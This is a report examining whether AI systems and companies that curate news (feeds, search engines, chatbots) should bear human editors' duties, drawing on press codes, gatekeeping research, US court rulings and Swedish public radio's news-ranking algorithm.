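# Should AI systems that curate information inherit the duties of human editors?

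## What human editors owe their readers, and why

News editors decide which events their audience hears about, in what order and in whose words. That power comes with duties, which rest on voluntary codes, contracts and, for broadcasters, law. Software now does part of this work. Ranking systems, such as those behind search pages and social media feeds, score items and show the highest-scoring ones first. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer in their own words, often after searching the web. Both curate, meaning that they select, order or summarise information that others produced.

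It is an open question whether editors' duties should pass to AI systems that curate information, or to the companies that run them. The answer depends first on what the duties are and why editors have them, since the case for extending a duty to a new setting is weak if the reason for it is absent there.

### One event, three ways

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas, captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug and weapons charges. The New York Times (2026) ran the news the next morning under a headline about President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela. Beside the main story, the editors placed another on how the CIA had learned Maduro's routines. They also ran an analysis of presidential power since Watergate and a feature on belongings stolen by the Nazis. The reporters supplemented Trump's statement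 that no American died by adding that, according to two US officials, about half a dozen soldiers were injured. The story mentioned the Venezuelan dead, at least 40 by an unnamed Venezuelan official's count, in the eighth paragraph, and the editors put the plans of Democrats in Congress to limit the president's war powers on page 11. The Washington Post (2026) ran a plainer headline about the seizure itself and a picture of a woman in Caracas protesting against the operation. Jem Bartholomew, in Columbia Journalism Review's *When to Publish News of War* (2026), praised much of the coverage but complained that the front pages dwelt on military detail at the expense of the people killed.

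Feeds have no single archived edition to examine, so the evidence concerns what spread. Goldin (2026), in *Fabricated and misrepresented images shared widely online after US removal of Maduro*, reported for the Associated Press that false pictures were still multiplying two days after the removal, and that Trump had shared several videos wrongly described as Venezuelans celebrating. PolitiFact examined other celebration videos and found AI-made crowds waving flags with the wrong number of stars. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used watermarks to trace some of the viral arrest photographs to Google's image tools. Real pictures competed for attention in the same way. According to Global Voices' *Action images from Venezuela serve as political messaging and narrative control* (2026), one black-and-white photograph of Trump with a slang threat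 drew about ten times the usual likes and eight times the usual shares for the channel that posted it.

Companies train many ranking systems to predict engagement: clicks, viewing time, replies and shares. Such a system rewords nothing. What drops out is everything around the item, above all who made it and whether anyone checked it. (The fact-checkers' findings show what circulated and what people rewarded, which is not quite the same as what any one feed placed first.)

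The third reader asked an AI assistant. Trump had announced the capture at 4:21 that morning. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that, a little before nine, journalists at *Wired* asked about it on the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and on the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT said it "didn't happen", and Perplexity attributed the claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* says that Claude and Gemini got it right. Two of the four answers therefore left out the whole event and suggested that the reader had fallen for a hoax.

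Old training data was only part of the cause. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) therefore blames the automated step that determines whether a chatbot searches the web. Searching costs money and takes time, and the companies do not disclose how that step works.

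These answers date from January 2026, and later tests have had mixed results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a test that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built from Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. That same week in August, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

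### The gatekeeper

Media scholars use the term "gatekeeping" for choosing which items reach an audience. The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the metaphor in the 1940s, and David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950) became the classic case study. White persuaded the wire editor of a morning paper in the American Midwest, with a circulation of about 30,000, to keep every news agency dispatch that reached his desk during one week of February 1949. At one o'clock each night, after finishing his pages, the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", went through the rejected dispatches and wrote on each why he had turned it down, if he could remember. White estimated that 12,400 column inches came in that week, though the categories in his table add up to 11,910. Mr. Gates used 1,297, roughly a tenth.

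Mr. Gates wrote "He's too Red" on one dispatch and "Propaganda" on sixteen. When White asked about his prejudices, he listed President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", which he admitted he didn't help much. That week an American cardinal criticised the agencies' reporting of Cardinal Mindszenty's trial in Hungary. All three agencies sent a story about his criticism, and Mr. Gates rejected it each time.

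White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, but his tallies support this less firmly than his anecdotes do. In 423 notes Mr. Gates dismissed the item as dull, trivial or otherwise not worth reporting. The other 910 were about choices between reports or the timing of a story, and in 640 of those his reason was that the page was full or the hour was late. Nearly half of all his reasons were therefore about space. A dispatch that had a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might have no chance at eleven.

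Later researchers doubted that wire editors decided much. Walter Gieber studied sixteen Wisconsin wire editors in 1956 and found that they were passive and did not really scrutinize what came in. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press wire. It ranked the types of news by how much the agency supplied and by how much the papers printed, and the two rankings correlated at .915, where 1 is a perfect match. Mr. Gates's own figures mostly show the same pattern. National politics made up 14.5 percent of what he received and 15.8 percent of what he used, and disasters made up 3.4 percent of both. Human interest stories were the exception, at 35 percent of what he received and 23 percent of what he used. Editors also faced pressure from above. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The roots of a sociology of news*, discuss White's study alongside one by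 Warren Breed, who looked at how newsrooms teach reporters to follow the paper's policy. Mr. Gates himself admitted that he liked stories slanted to fit his paper's policy.

The standard account of gatekeeping by 2009, from Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos, placed it at several levels, from the individual through routines and organisations to society at large. Voinea (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds software as another level. On this account, the objective that engineers give a ranking system works as its news values. They can tune it for engagement, which lets attention-grabbing items through, or for diversity, which lets neglected ones through. The power to select therefore moves to whoever sets the objective. The results need not be novel. Voinea cites Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis, who found in 2019 that Google News recommended much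 the same mainstream outlets to different users. Voinea's article synthesises other people's work rather than measuring anything itself, and its claim about objectives fits feeds better than assistants. In the Maduro case, the selection depended on a rule about when a web search was worth running, and probably nobody thought of that rule as a news judgement.

Another difference from 1949 is that a story editors reject can still reach the public. White observed that when the wire editor rejected a story, the work of everyone who had passed it along was wasted. Bauder (2025), in *Graphic video of Kirk shooting was everywhere online*, described how American news organisations declined to show the moment a gunman shot the activist Charlie Kirk, while the video spread widely on social media.

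### Six duties and the codes behind them

Most of the wording below comes from three documents. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) is from the United States. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025) sets out the Editors' Code for British newspapers and magazines. Ofcom's *Section five* (2021) is the part of its code for British broadcasters that covers impartiality and accuracy.

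Verification means checking a claim against evidence before publishing it. The Society tells American journalists to "verify information before releasing it", and accepts neither speed nor format as an excuse. It also asks them to take special care "not to misrepresent or oversimplify in promoting, previewing or summarizing a ...", which is striking now that machines write so many of the summaries. The Editors' Code asks newspapers to guard against anything "inaccurate, misleading or distorted", including pictures and headlines that the article does not support. The *Times* assessed the photograph of the handcuffed Maduro before printing it, even though Trump had posted it himself. CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) discusses the column in which the paper's director of photography explained how it did so. A related duty is sourcing, which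 means saying where a claim comes from accurately enough for a reader to check it.

Correction means publicly acknowledging an error as well as fixing it, so that people who saw the error can learn of it. British editors must correct a significant inaccuracy "promptly and with due prominence", with an apology where appropriate. American journalists should correct mistakes prominently and explain the correction. Broadcasters should normally correct errors quickly and on air.

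The codes disagree about balance. Ofcom requires "due impartiality", which means that broadcasters must avoid taking sides to the extent "adequate or appropriate" for the programme's subject and type. They need not give every view equal time, and they may achieve impartiality across a series of linked programmes. They must also give views due weight and not misrepresent views or facts. This requirement is the closest Ofcom's section on impartiality comes to a rule against false balance, which is presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. A broadcaster that presented a lone dissenter's view and a settled finding as equally supported would be giving the dissenter more than due weight.

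The BBC goes further. Its Editorial Guidelines that took effect in September 2025 moved impartiality ahead of accuracy, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* noted. Tim Davie, then its director-general, called impartiality the corporation's "very essence". A writer in Documentary magazine doubts that any broadcaster can appear entirely unbiased to everyone. The order matters less if impartiality must be "due", because impartiality that ignored the facts would not meet that standard.

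Newspapers don't owe their readers impartiality. The Editors' Code protects their freedom to be partisan, and Novara Media's *Editorial Standards Code*, drawn from a different British press code, grants publishers the same freedom. The Chartered Institute of Journalists' *Journalism History for Sunday 4th January 2026* (2026) recorded that right-leaning British papers hailed Maduro's capture as a decisive blow. They broke no rule by doing so. A partisan paper must still be accurate and clearly distinguish between comment, conjecture and fact.

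In the American code, the public interest is a reason to publish: journalists have "a special obligation to serve as watchdogs over public affairs and government". In the Editors' Code it is mostly a defence. An editor who intrudes on someone's privacy or uses a hidden camera must show a reasonable belief that this would serve the public interest, for instance by exposing crime or protecting public health, and that the intrusion was proportionate. The public interest can also be a reason not to publish, which is harder to judge. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that the *Times* and the *Post* had learned of the operation shortly before it began and kept quiet to protect the troops. TheWrap's *NY Times Didn't Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin's Request* carried a denial from Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the *Times*, who said the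 paper had not held a story at the government's request and had no verified details to publish.

Editorial independence means keeping owners, advertisers and governments from deciding what is reported. The Society tells journalists to deny advertisers and donors favoured treatment and to "resist internal and external pressure to influence coverage". The Editors' Code has no such general clause. It bars financial journalists from profiting from advance information, but it does not stop a proprietor from setting the paper's editorial position. Ofcom, by contrast, bars broadcasting licence holders from airing their own opinions on political controversies.

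Accountability, the last of the six, means answering for what one publishes. American journalists are expected to explain their choices to the audience and expose misconduct in their own organisations. British publishers must run a complaints procedure and print in full any ruling against them by the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator that enforces the Editors' Code.

Editors' duties vary in how binding they are. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists calls its code "entirely voluntary", attaches no penalties to it, and holds that the First Amendment would forbid enforcing it. In Britain, the Editors' Code binds publishers by contract, and only those that have signed up with IPSO. The Communications Act 2003 makes due impartiality a legal duty, but only for broadcasters. A British editor could therefore give a story a partisan treatment in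 a newspaper but not on television. None of these texts was written with machine editors in mind. The Editors' Code was open for consultation until April 2026, and the law firm Wiggin quotes IPSO's interim position that "people not technology should make the final decisions".

Editors also break their codes. IPSO found that an article in *The Telegraph* breached the accuracy clause. CIPR's *Professional bodies join forces to call for renewed commitment to accuracy* records that the ruling led two professional bodies to issue a joint appeal for more care. Press Gazette, a journalism trade paper, had to publish a ruling against itself. Such rulings generally begin with a complaint, so they reveal little about how common errors are. But they do suggest that a fair comparison would measure software against what editors do as well as what their codes require.

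### Why editors have these duties

One reason editors owe duties to their readers is that they have power over what people pay attention to. *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) describes news organisations as gatekeepers of "the common attention space most of us inhabit", and few people will discuss what they leave out. This power has limits. The Iowa editors largely passed on what the wire sent them, and editors today cannot keep a video from the public even when they agree to. These limits weaken the case for holding editors to the duty more than they weaken the principle behind it. If power creates the duty, then the duty grows and shrinks with that power, and it applies to whoever now decides what millions of people see.

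Editors owe duties to their readers partly because readers rely on them. The subscribers to Mr. Gates's paper never saw the nine-tenths he threw away and could not have checked much of what he printed. Ofcom gives audience trust as a reason for its rules on broadcast news. Reliance also helps to explain why a partisan paper may take sides but may not invent facts. Readers who know a paper's politics can allow for its slant, but not for facts it has made up. Similarly, Ofcom lets the standard vary with what an audience expects and with how clearly a programme signals its approach. By that measure, the Perplexity answer was a bad failure, because the company invited reliance by advertising accurate, real-time answers.

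Editors also owe something to the people in the news, who never chose the paper. The Society asks journalists to weigh the public's need for information against the harm it may do, and gives private people more control over information about themselves than people who seek power. The Editors' Code has clauses on children, grief and suicide. In the *Press Gazette* case, the story included an allegation that a former councillor had admitted a sexual offence. The reporter had emailed him five days before publication, but the email did not mention that allegation, and he said it went to a council address he no longer used. An error like that can ruin someone even if only a few hundred people read it, so this reason for editors' duties does not depend on audience size in the way that power over attention does.

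A final argument bases editors' duties on the legal privileges of the press. Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, argue that journalism enjoys special protection under human rights law because of its role in a democracy, and that this status brings duties with it. They cite the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that it is "incumbent" on the press to impart information and ideas on matters of public interest. In the United States, however, the First Amendment protects careless newspapers as well as careful ones, so there the duties can only be moral. The argument also applies only to those who claim the protection. If a technology company asks a court to treat its ranking as protected editorial judgement, it is fair to ask what the company owes in return. A company that calls itself a mere conduit avoids this argument,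 but the arguments from power, reliance and harm still apply to it.

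## Whether a ranking system is a conduit, an editor or an adviser

People argued over the duties of Google's search engine long before they could ask a chatbot about the news. In 2009 Adam Raff, co-founder of a British search engine called Foundem, complained in the *New York Times* that Google had pushed his site so far down its results that it had all but vanished from the internet. He wanted "search neutrality", under which results would be comprehensive, impartial and based only on relevance. In 2013 Bruce Brown and Alan Davidson argued in the same newspaper that a search engine picks results much as an editor picks stories for the front page, and that the government should leave both alone.

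The law professor Grimmelmann (2014) argues in *Speech Engines* that Raff treated Google as a conduit, while his opponents treated it as an editor. In Grimmelmann's view, both overlooked the people searching, who need an adviser.

### Three models and the duty each implies

A conduit carries what other people say, and its duty is to treat them equally. American law forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably among their customers, and scholars who see Google as a conduit want similar rules for how it treats websites. They describe search as a map, which ought to be accurate, or as traffic, which Google ought not to divert towards its own services. Since a conduit does not judge what passes through it, it is also not to blame when a page it unknowingly links to defames someone.

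On the editor view, a search engine speaks for itself when it ranks sites. A page of results is Google's opinion about which sites deserve a visit, and a site that ranks badly has no more claim on Google than a rejected columnist has on a newspaper. Eric Goldman, another law professor, calls search engine bias "both necessary and desirable". But an editor is also responsible for what it publishes, including any defamation.

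Google has claimed at different times to be a conduit, an editor and an adviser. In 2006, when a children's website sued over its ranking, Google's lawyer said that the company's assessment of sites was "entirely subjective". In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued because Google's autocomplete function linked her name with prostitution, and the company said that the suggestions reflected "several objective factors". Grimmelmann adds that Google's critics are just as inconsistent, because they want it to show the web as it is except when the results would be bad.

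Grimmelmann's own model starts from the query of a user who has a purpose and wants help choosing among sites. A good adviser adopts that purpose, looks for the information, reports back and lets the user decide. He therefore argues that the law should protect users' access to search engines and ensure that the engines are loyal to them. Loyalty matters because the search company knows far more than the user about what is on the web. If it sends someone to a shop in return for an undisclosed commission, the user cannot tell.

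Grimmelmann defines loyalty by borrowing from the law on trustees, lawyers and others who hold power over someone else's interests. A search company must not let its conflicts of interest shape the results, return results it knows to be irrelevant, misuse users' queries, or conceal important facts about how it ranks. Users can waive these duties, but only if they understand what they are giving up.

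The models give different answers to Raff's complaint. If Google is a conduit, Foundem should win, provided its site really is better than the alternatives. If Google is an editor, Foundem loses at once. If Google is an adviser, the outcome depends on what the company believed. Google may rank Foundem low if it thinks users will prefer other sites, since people want different things and no ranking is wrong in itself. But the low ranking is dishonest if Google's own measurements show that most users wanted Foundem. Grimmelmann thinks the US Federal Trade Commission came close to this view in 2013, when it dropped the search bias part of its inquiry because Google had introduced its own specialised results mainly to serve users better.

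The test is sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to apply because search companies keep their measurements of what users want private.

Loyalty also covers only some of an editor's duties. It rules out favours to advertisers and requires some openness, so it covers much of independence and accountability but little of balance or the public interest. Grimmelmann's adviser finds sites for the user to read, whereas an AI assistant reads and summarises them for the user. A loyal assistant would therefore also have to summarise with care.

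### The case for editorial judgement

Two years earlier, Google had paid for a paper that made a thorough case for treating search engines as editors. In *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, Volokh and Falk (2012) argued that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech protects search results as fully as it protects newspapers. When Volokh posted the paper on his blog, he said he had written it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic".

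The paper relies on two Supreme Court rulings. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply to critical newspapers, because the choice of what to print belongs to the editor. In 1995 it allowed the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay and lesbian group, although they had admitted nearly everyone else. Someone can therefore be speaking even when they only assemble other people's contributions. A search engine selects far more narrowly than the parade organisers did, since its first page holds a tiny fraction of the sites that might be relevant.

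Volokh and Falk don't think that automation changes this, because people write the algorithms. When Google's engineers decided to treat links from other sites as a sign of a page's value, they made an editorial judgement, and the software applies it. Google never promised neutrality, they add, just as the *New York Times* didn't make a legally binding promise with its slogan "All the News That's Fit to Print". They answer the worry about market power by contrasting search with cable television. In the 1990s the Court let the government make cable companies carry local stations, because a cable operator could physically cut a household off from a rival channel. They argue that Google can't do that, and that users who find its results skewed will switch to another search engine, which takes one click.

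The two federal rulings available to cite in 2012 both favoured Google, but that may not show that the analogy between search engines and editors is a good one. In *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, Tushnet (2016) recorded a discussant of a paper by Heather Whitney and Robert Mark Simpson as noting that most such cases set technology giants against people with little money or no lawyer. The analogy also protects some unattractive conduct. In 2014 a federal court in New York relied on it to dismiss a suit against the Chinese search engine Baidu by writers who said it had kept their pro-democracy work out of its results. Linking to a page is also a weaker act than publishing it. *Straining analogies to make sense of* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, points out that search results do not signal Google's support for a page in the way people expect of a publisher.

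Even if Volokh and Falk are right, their argument limits only what the state may enforce, and leaves open what a search company ought to do. In its 1974 ruling, the Supreme Court called a responsible press "an undoubtedly desirable goal" but said that governments could not legislate it. A company that claims an editor's freedom is therefore in the same position as an American newspaper, which has many moral duties to its readers and few legal ones.

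### What the courts decided about feeds

Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from suppressing posts, and trade associations for the companies sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to send both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds and ignored everything else the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by four colleagues, also explained how the Constitution applies to those feeds.

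The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. Kagan observed that the law would force Facebook to stop disfavouring posts that support Nazi ideology or encourage teenage suicide. She wrote that Facebook and YouTube make the same kind of choice as an opinion-page editor when they apply their published standards to their main feeds. It is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance", she added. She gave no weight to the companies' size. In its 1974 ruling, the Court had discussed for six pages the complaint that a few owners dominated the press, but still sided with the newspaper.

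Kagan's opinion did not settle the status of algorithms in general. In a footnote she set aside feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to exclude a message and write software to find it, the constitution protects their choice, but it might not protect software that simply shows each user whatever that user will probably like. She also asked whether any human being has chosen not to express a particular view when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts those are.

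Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, doubted the newspaper comparison. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data in a day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains, and argued that nobody could discern a shared message in it. He added that programmers often can't explain what their AI systems decide. In his view, the only binding part of the judgment was that the trade associations had not yet proved their case.

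Lawyers disagree about how much the decision covers. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024), in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms*, take it to cover choices that companies make through algorithms, while EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* stresses how narrow it is. Both had filed briefs in the case, so both had a stake in how it was read. Sieff and colleagues filed theirs for a former congressman, and EPIC, a privacy group, urged a narrow ruling.

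On either reading, a company has a stronger claim to an editor's freedom if it has standards and applies them. A company whose feed is optimized only for engagement has the weakest claim, though its feed can do as much as any other to determine what people see. The Court also left open whether the two states could require platforms to tell users why their posts were removed. Alito noted that many platforms already explain such decisions, some to comply with European law. A legal duty to explain therefore has better prospects in the United States than a legal duty to be balanced.

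### Freedom without liability

Newspapers can choose what to print, but they are liable for what they choose. If a paper prints a libellous letter from a reader, the victim can sue the paper. In America, online services are mostly exempt from this liability because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating them as the publisher of what other people post. Critics complain that the companies call their feeds editorial products when a state tries to regulate them, but other people's speech when someone sues for damages.

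Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court used the companies' first claim against the second. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that, according to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok had recommended on her For You page. A lower court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024). The judges reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own expression under the constitution, it is also the company's own speech under Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024) noted that the judges contrasted the For You page with TikTok's search function. The company would have had a better defence if Nylah had searched for the video herself. The judges'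 distinction between what people ask for and what a company pushes at them is close to the one that separates Grimmelmann's adviser from an editor.

Goldman (2024), the defender of search bias, was scathing in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objecting that the judges had relied on a Supreme Court decision that never mentions the statute they were interpreting. Rozenshtein (2024), in *Section 230 Isn’t the First Amendment for the Internet*, replied more fully to the complaint about having it both ways. What Congress intended with the statute, he wrote, "has nothing to do with what the First Amendment protects". Constitutional protection depends on whether choosing the posts is a form of expression, while protection under the statute depends on who wrote them, so TikTok can win on both points without contradicting itself. The statute's history supports him. In 1995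 a New York court treated an online service as a publisher partly because it had removed some offensive posts, and Congress passed Section 230 so that services could edit without that risk.

This clears the companies of inconsistency, but they may still owe something in return. The threat of a libel suit is one reason newspapers check facts, and a company that has an editor's freedom without that threat has more need to accept duties voluntarily. Losing immunity would not by itself impose an editor's duties either. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, approved of the result and distinguished losing immunity from being at fault. Anderson's mother would still have to prove that TikTok had done something wrong.

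Other courts have ruled differently. In *M.P. v. Meta*, decided in February 2025, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claim. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. AI assistants may therefore be protected neither by Section 230, since they compose their own sentences, nor by the First Amendment. Defamation suits have begun to test this.

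### For and against passing the duties on

These rulings concern what governments and plaintiffs can force companies to do. Whether the companies ought to behave like editors anyway depends on how far the reasons for editors' duties apply to them. One of those reasons, power over selection, clearly applies. Facebook's users share more than 100 billion messages a day, and a given person's feed shows almost none of what could appear there. By comparison, Mr. Gates, the wire editor of 1949, printed a tenth of what reached him.

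Reliance may also be greater. People who ask a question don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. This weakens Volokh and Falk's assurance that dissatisfied users will switch. A reader told by ChatGPT that the capture of Maduro "didn't happen" would have learned the truth within hours from almost any other source. But someone who got a wrong answer about a local council candidate might never find out, and so would have no reason to switch.

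The argument from concentration concerns the future. In October 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a journalism conference that chatbots could become the default source of facts within a decade. He expected people to take "virtually all" straightforward factual questions to them, such as who is running for office. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) relayed the forecast from a report in *Fortune*, along with a Pew survey in which 10 percent of Americans already used chatbots this way. The publisher says that an AI drafted the article and people edited it. Narayanan expects hallucinations, false statements that chatbots make up, to become rarer, and he compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now treat as an authority. He said the shift was neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

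If he is right, a handful of companies will answer most people's factual questions, and an error in one system could mislead millions at once. But 10 percent is far from a default, and a forecast is a weak reason to impose duties today. It is a better reason to work out what those duties should be before habits become fixed.

One objection is that a search engine or an assistant serves one person at a time, while an editor makes a single front page for everyone. Duties such as balance and public interest depend on that shared page. Grimmelmann reports that a fifth of the queries Google received each day used a combination of words that nobody had tried before. It's hard to say what a balanced answer to [thai groceries in fresno], one of his examples, would be. The objection is strong for most of what people ask, but weaker for the news, where very many people ask nearly the same thing and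 one company's rules shape all the answers. For example, the step that determined whether ChatGPT searched the web that January morning applied to many readers.

Paternalism is a more serious worry. Grimmelmann considers a user who searches only for videos of people hurting themselves, and another who types [climate change is bs]. Some critics would have the search engine gently educate them. He replies that people know better than Google what they want to find out, and that forcing unwanted results on them would treat them like Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the authorities force to watch films to reform him. He also points out that critics make conflicting accusations, that Google shows everyone the same popular sites and that it seals each user in a private bubble.

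His reply is a sound argument against a duty to broaden people's minds, but not against duties to verify, source and correct information. Someone who asks a factual question wants a true answer, so giving one doesn't override anyone's wishes. His reply also doesn't fit feeds very well, because they can show people things they didn't ask for, as TikTok did when it showed Nylah Anderson a video that, by her mother's account, she had not requested.

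A newspaper can send a reporter to the scene or telephone an official, whereas a ranking system has only what others have already published. It would be unfair to demand checks that a company cannot make. But Mr. Gates had no reporters in Hungary or Washington either. He relied on the news agencies to verify their dispatches, and he still owed his readers an honest selection from them. A company without reporters can say where a claim comes from, admit when a story is unconfirmed and correct its own mistakes.

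In his talk, Narayanan argued that newsrooms combine reporting, analysis, fact-checking and distribution because of history and economics, and that nothing requires them to stay together. If AI companies take over distribution, they could take on the duties that go with it and leave original verification to the people who report. But publishers need the chatbots' audience more than an AI company needs any one publisher, so licensing fees may fall short of what the journalism is worth. Narayanan called this imbalance the "real crisis" and proposed giving journalists a say in how AI companies shape their algorithms, perhaps with a tax on AI and social media companies as well. Without some such arrangement, publishers would gradually do less of the checking that AI companies rely on.

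### Who would bear the duty

This report has so far used "the system" and "the company" almost interchangeably, but a duty needs someone to bear it. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) defines editorial authority in a way that helps separate the two. Its review of 209 works covers newsrooms that adopt AI, but the definition also fits chatbots that answer the public. Editorial authority combines decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims people accept as knowledge) and responsibility (who can be called to account).

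A traditional newspaper decides what to look up, writes the story, lends it credibility and takes responsibility for it. With ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, these roles were divided. OpenAI's staff had designed the step that determined whether to search, and the AI model wrote the words. The answer's credibility came partly from the company's reputation and partly from a fluent, confident manner, with no reporting behind it. Only OpenAI could be responsible, because it can publish a correction, redesign the product or pay damages. An AI model has no money or professional standing to lose, and the company is the one that retrains or withdraws it.

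OpenAI can be responsible for those words even if nobody there chose them or could have predicted them, though that lack of choice and foresight is close to what troubled Barrett and Alito. Newspaper owners answer for articles they have never read, because they hire the reporters, set the procedures and profit from the result. An AI company has much the same relationship to its model's answers. It can't approve each one in advance, but it can test the model on breaking news, look for patterns of error and act on complaints. Instructions that tell a model to check its sources or admit doubt can help the company meet its duty, as a style guide helps a newsroom, but the company still has to answer for the failure if they don't work.

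It is harder to say who is responsible when a news organisation uses another company's AI. Sorrentino and colleagues describe journalists increasingly deferring to what the software produces, and decisions passing from the newsroom to the technology companies that supply it. A British newspaper that publishes faulty AI summaries must still correct them under the Editors' Code, but it may be unable to change the model that wrote them, and a small paper is unlikely to persuade the supplier to change it.

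## News value built into ranking: Swedish public radio and a Dutch newspaper

A news organisation that builds its own ranking system clearly bears the editorial duties for it, because it employs the editors, owns the software and answers to the audience. The difficulty is turning a duty such as serving the public interest into numbers that a computer can sort. Sweden's public radio broadcaster and a Dutch financial newspaper have both done this and explained how.

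### How Swedish public radio ranks its news

Sveriges Radio has a formal duty to select well. The licence it held until the end of 2025, quoted in its report for that year, required it to choose subjects for what is "relevant and essential". In a radio bulletin, an editor does this by deciding the running order. Online, editors spent many hours reordering stories on about 40 news playlists and websites, including one for each of the broadcaster's 26 local stations. In September 2020 the local stations began to leave this work to an algorithm. Zachrison (2020), then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, describes how it works in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

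A reporter files each story as an audio clip of a minute or two that makes sense without a presenter's introduction. Before the clip goes out, an editor rates its magnitude. An "extraordinary" story dominates the day, a "large" one is an exclusive or concerns many people, a "standard" one gives new and relevant information, and a "light" one adds variety. The editor also rates how well the story meets what the broadcaster calls "SR values". The criteria include whether the reporter was on location, whether the story comes from a place or community that journalists rarely cover, whether the people affected speak in it, whether it grew out of contact with listeners, and whether it has strong emotion and compelling sound. Finally, the editor sets the story's life span, which is short for a traffic jam and long for an investigation.

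The software combines these ratings into one score and sorts the clips by it. Each clip's score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong SR values starts at 25 points, enough to lead the page on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings overtakes it. Freshness counts for so much that the morning's most important story may be well down the list by evening, unless an editor has intervened.

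Swedish public radio uses almost no personal data to rank its news playlists, though its podcast recommendations come from a system that learns as people use it. *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023), a software company's interview with Zachrison, reports that listeners could choose a location and hear clips from there, while a playlist built around topics they had picked was still a prototype. Two people who open the same local playlist at the same moment should therefore hear the same stories in the same order. This gives the playlists a shared front page, which search engines lack, and that lack was one objection to giving search engines an editor's duties.

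Editors can overrule the order by changing the ratings behind it. Olle Zachrison explains in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* that an editor who thinks a story is too low can raise its ratings and refresh the list, for instance if the story proved bigger than it first seemed. The local desks rate the stories, which is meant to prevent a bias towards the big cities. The national desk uses the scores to find good stories from around the country, according to Radio World's *Sveriges Radio Receives EBU Tech & Innovation Award*.

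One early problem was that the local desks rated nearly everything "standard". If most stories have the same rating, the public-service part of the formula has little effect, and their order depends mainly on when they came out.

### What the system changed

The broadcaster's own figures are encouraging, but they are only correlations. Kocik reports that stories with its distinctive values got 28 percent more engagement. In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), Zachrison said that an analysis of 32,600 clips found 30 to 40 percent more listening for stories that rated highly on both news value and SR values. These correlations are suspect because a high rating also moves a clip towards the start of the playlist, where more people will hear it whatever its merits.

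*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), outside researchers' ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, supports Zachrison's claim that the system got reporters out of the office. But it attributes the main effects to the rating categories rather than the automatic sorting. Once reporters knew that being on location earned credit, they went on location more. The ratings also gave managers a steady supply of data they could use to audit the newsroom and intervene. An earlier article about the same project, *Managing Public Service*, found that managers saw this data as a kind of capital, useful for many purposes besides sorting the news.

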